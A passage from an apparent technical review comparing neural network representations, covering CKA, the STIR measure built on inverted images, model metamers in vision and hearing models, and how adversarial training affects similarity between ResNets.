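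Klabunde and colleagues observed that, for ordinary networks, the inverted image looks almost the same as the seed. It is in effect an adversarial example designed to produce a particular representation instead of a label. Springer's earlier comparison of robust and ordinary source networks used the same kind of attack. A low CKA on inverted images mostly means that the alteration didn't transfer to the second network, which still responds as it would to the seed. If a study found that this version of CKA correlated with transfer rates, it would partly be comparing two measures of transfer.

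Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, use the same idea to ask which changes both networks ignore. For each image in a set X, they make a synthetic one that network A represents almost identically, as Athanasiadis's team later did for stitching. This gives a second set X′. They then compare network B with itself:

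STIR(B | A) = average of CKA( B(X), B(X′) )

STIR stands for Similarity Through Inverted Representations. A high value means that B also represents the two sets similarly. The table gives results for ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, at the layer before classification. In each of the first two pairs, the networks differ only in their random seed.

| Pair | CKA on ordinary images | STIR in the two directions |
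|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary networks | 0.97 | 0.61 and 0.56 |
| Two adversarially trained networks | 0.94 | 0.93 and 0.94 |
| One of each | 0.54 | 0.51 (images made on the robust network) and 0.41 (made on the ordinary one) |

CKA rates the two ordinary networks as slightly more similar than the two robust ones, while STIR rates them as much less similar. The ordinary networks' predictions agreed on 52% of the constructed images in one direction and 35% in the other, compared with about 90% for the robust pair. The behavioural and representational scores therefore rank the two pairs the same way when both use the constructed images.

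Nanda and colleagues explain the failure of ordinary CKA in causal terms. An invariance is a change to the input that leaves the representation unchanged. To identify invariances, an experimenter has to intervene on the input, because nobody can work out how a network responds to a change in one feature from images in which that feature never changes on its own. Adversarial attacks also intervene on the input, so transfer rates can expose differences that CKA on a test set misses.

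Two networks can share all their adversarial examples without sharing all their invariances. Suppose one network has a species neuron and an equally strong colour neuron but outputs only the species, and another has just the species neuron. Their outputs always match, so every attack transfers. But an image made to match the second network's representation can have any colour, and the first network's colour neuron would respond to the change. If the new colours are random, STIR is 0.5 when images are matched on the second network and compared on the first, and 1 in the reverse direction. Transfer depends on the features that affect the output, while STIR also counts features that the readout ignores.

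The team also searched for images that A represents alike and B represents as differently as possible. STIR then fell below 0.1 for every pair, including the two robust networks. A targeted search can therefore find changes that affect only one of two very similar networks. However, this search starts from noise and has no perturbation budget, so it provides little evidence about small alterations to photographs.

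In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran a related test on models of vision and hearing. A model metamer is an image or sound that produces nearly the same activations as a natural one at a chosen stage of a network. The researchers made metamers from noise, kept only those that the network put in the same class as the original, and gave them to other networks and to people.

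Other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet-50, and many of these metamers looked like noise to people. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. The metamers that other networks recognised best were mostly those that people also recognised, which suggests that the failures come from peculiarities of individual networks rather than a general gap between machines and people. The team acknowledge that the search may not sample a network's metamers evenly, so comparisons between networks are less certain than the overall pattern.

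### Similarity under adversarial training

Jones and colleagues found that similarity between architectures on inverted images rises with adversarial robustness, and concluded that robust networks tend towards one universal set of representations. The overlap between robust and ordinary networks was asymmetric, which fits the suggestion in *Uncovering Universal Features* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) that one slightly robust network may reveal features of every ordinary network trained on the same distribution.

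Klabunde and colleagues repeated the comparison with four indices and three datasets. On inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets. Prediction agreement also rose on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the two datasets for which they show it. On ordinary images, similarity rose consistently only on the full ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only the nearest-neighbour index correlated significantly with robustness. The original result is therefore not specific to CKA, but on ordinary images it depends on the dataset.

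The type of adversarial training also affects the measured similarity. Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with three adversarial training methods that gave similar accuracy on ordinary and attacked images. STIR between networks trained by different methods was typically only about 0.5, compared with more than 0.9 for two networks trained by the same standard method. This suggests that robustness alone does not lead to a universal representation.

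Feather and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes a model's metamers easier for people to recognise, but that the model's robustness doesn't explain how much easier. Across 26 vision models, robustness correlated with human recognition of the metamers at 0.73, mostly because the adversarially trained models scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much better. Feather and colleagues suggest that adversarial training removes invariances peculiar to one network. Other networks also recognised the metamers of adversarially trained models better, which would be hard to explain if the training had only replaced old peculiarities with new ones.

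The cause is less clear. In the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, resistance to input noise did not constrain the hidden representation, because that resistance depends only on the function the whole network computes. The same reasoning applies to resistance to adversarial examples. Adversarial training may instead narrow the range of functions a network can learn, for example by discouraging reliance on faint patterns that differ between networks. Networks that rely on the same visible features would then have fewer ways to differ, on constructed images as well as ordinary ones.

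Raw transfer rates can hide this convergence, because direct attacks on robust networks often fail too. In tests by Wang and Zheng's team, attacks rarely transferred between adversarially trained networks, but they still succeeded roughly a seventh to two fifths as often as direct attacks. In a sample that mixes robust and ordinary networks, CKA and raw transfer could correlate weakly or even negatively simply because the most similar pairs are the hardest to fool. Resistant targets helped reverse the correlation across families of language models in a similar way.
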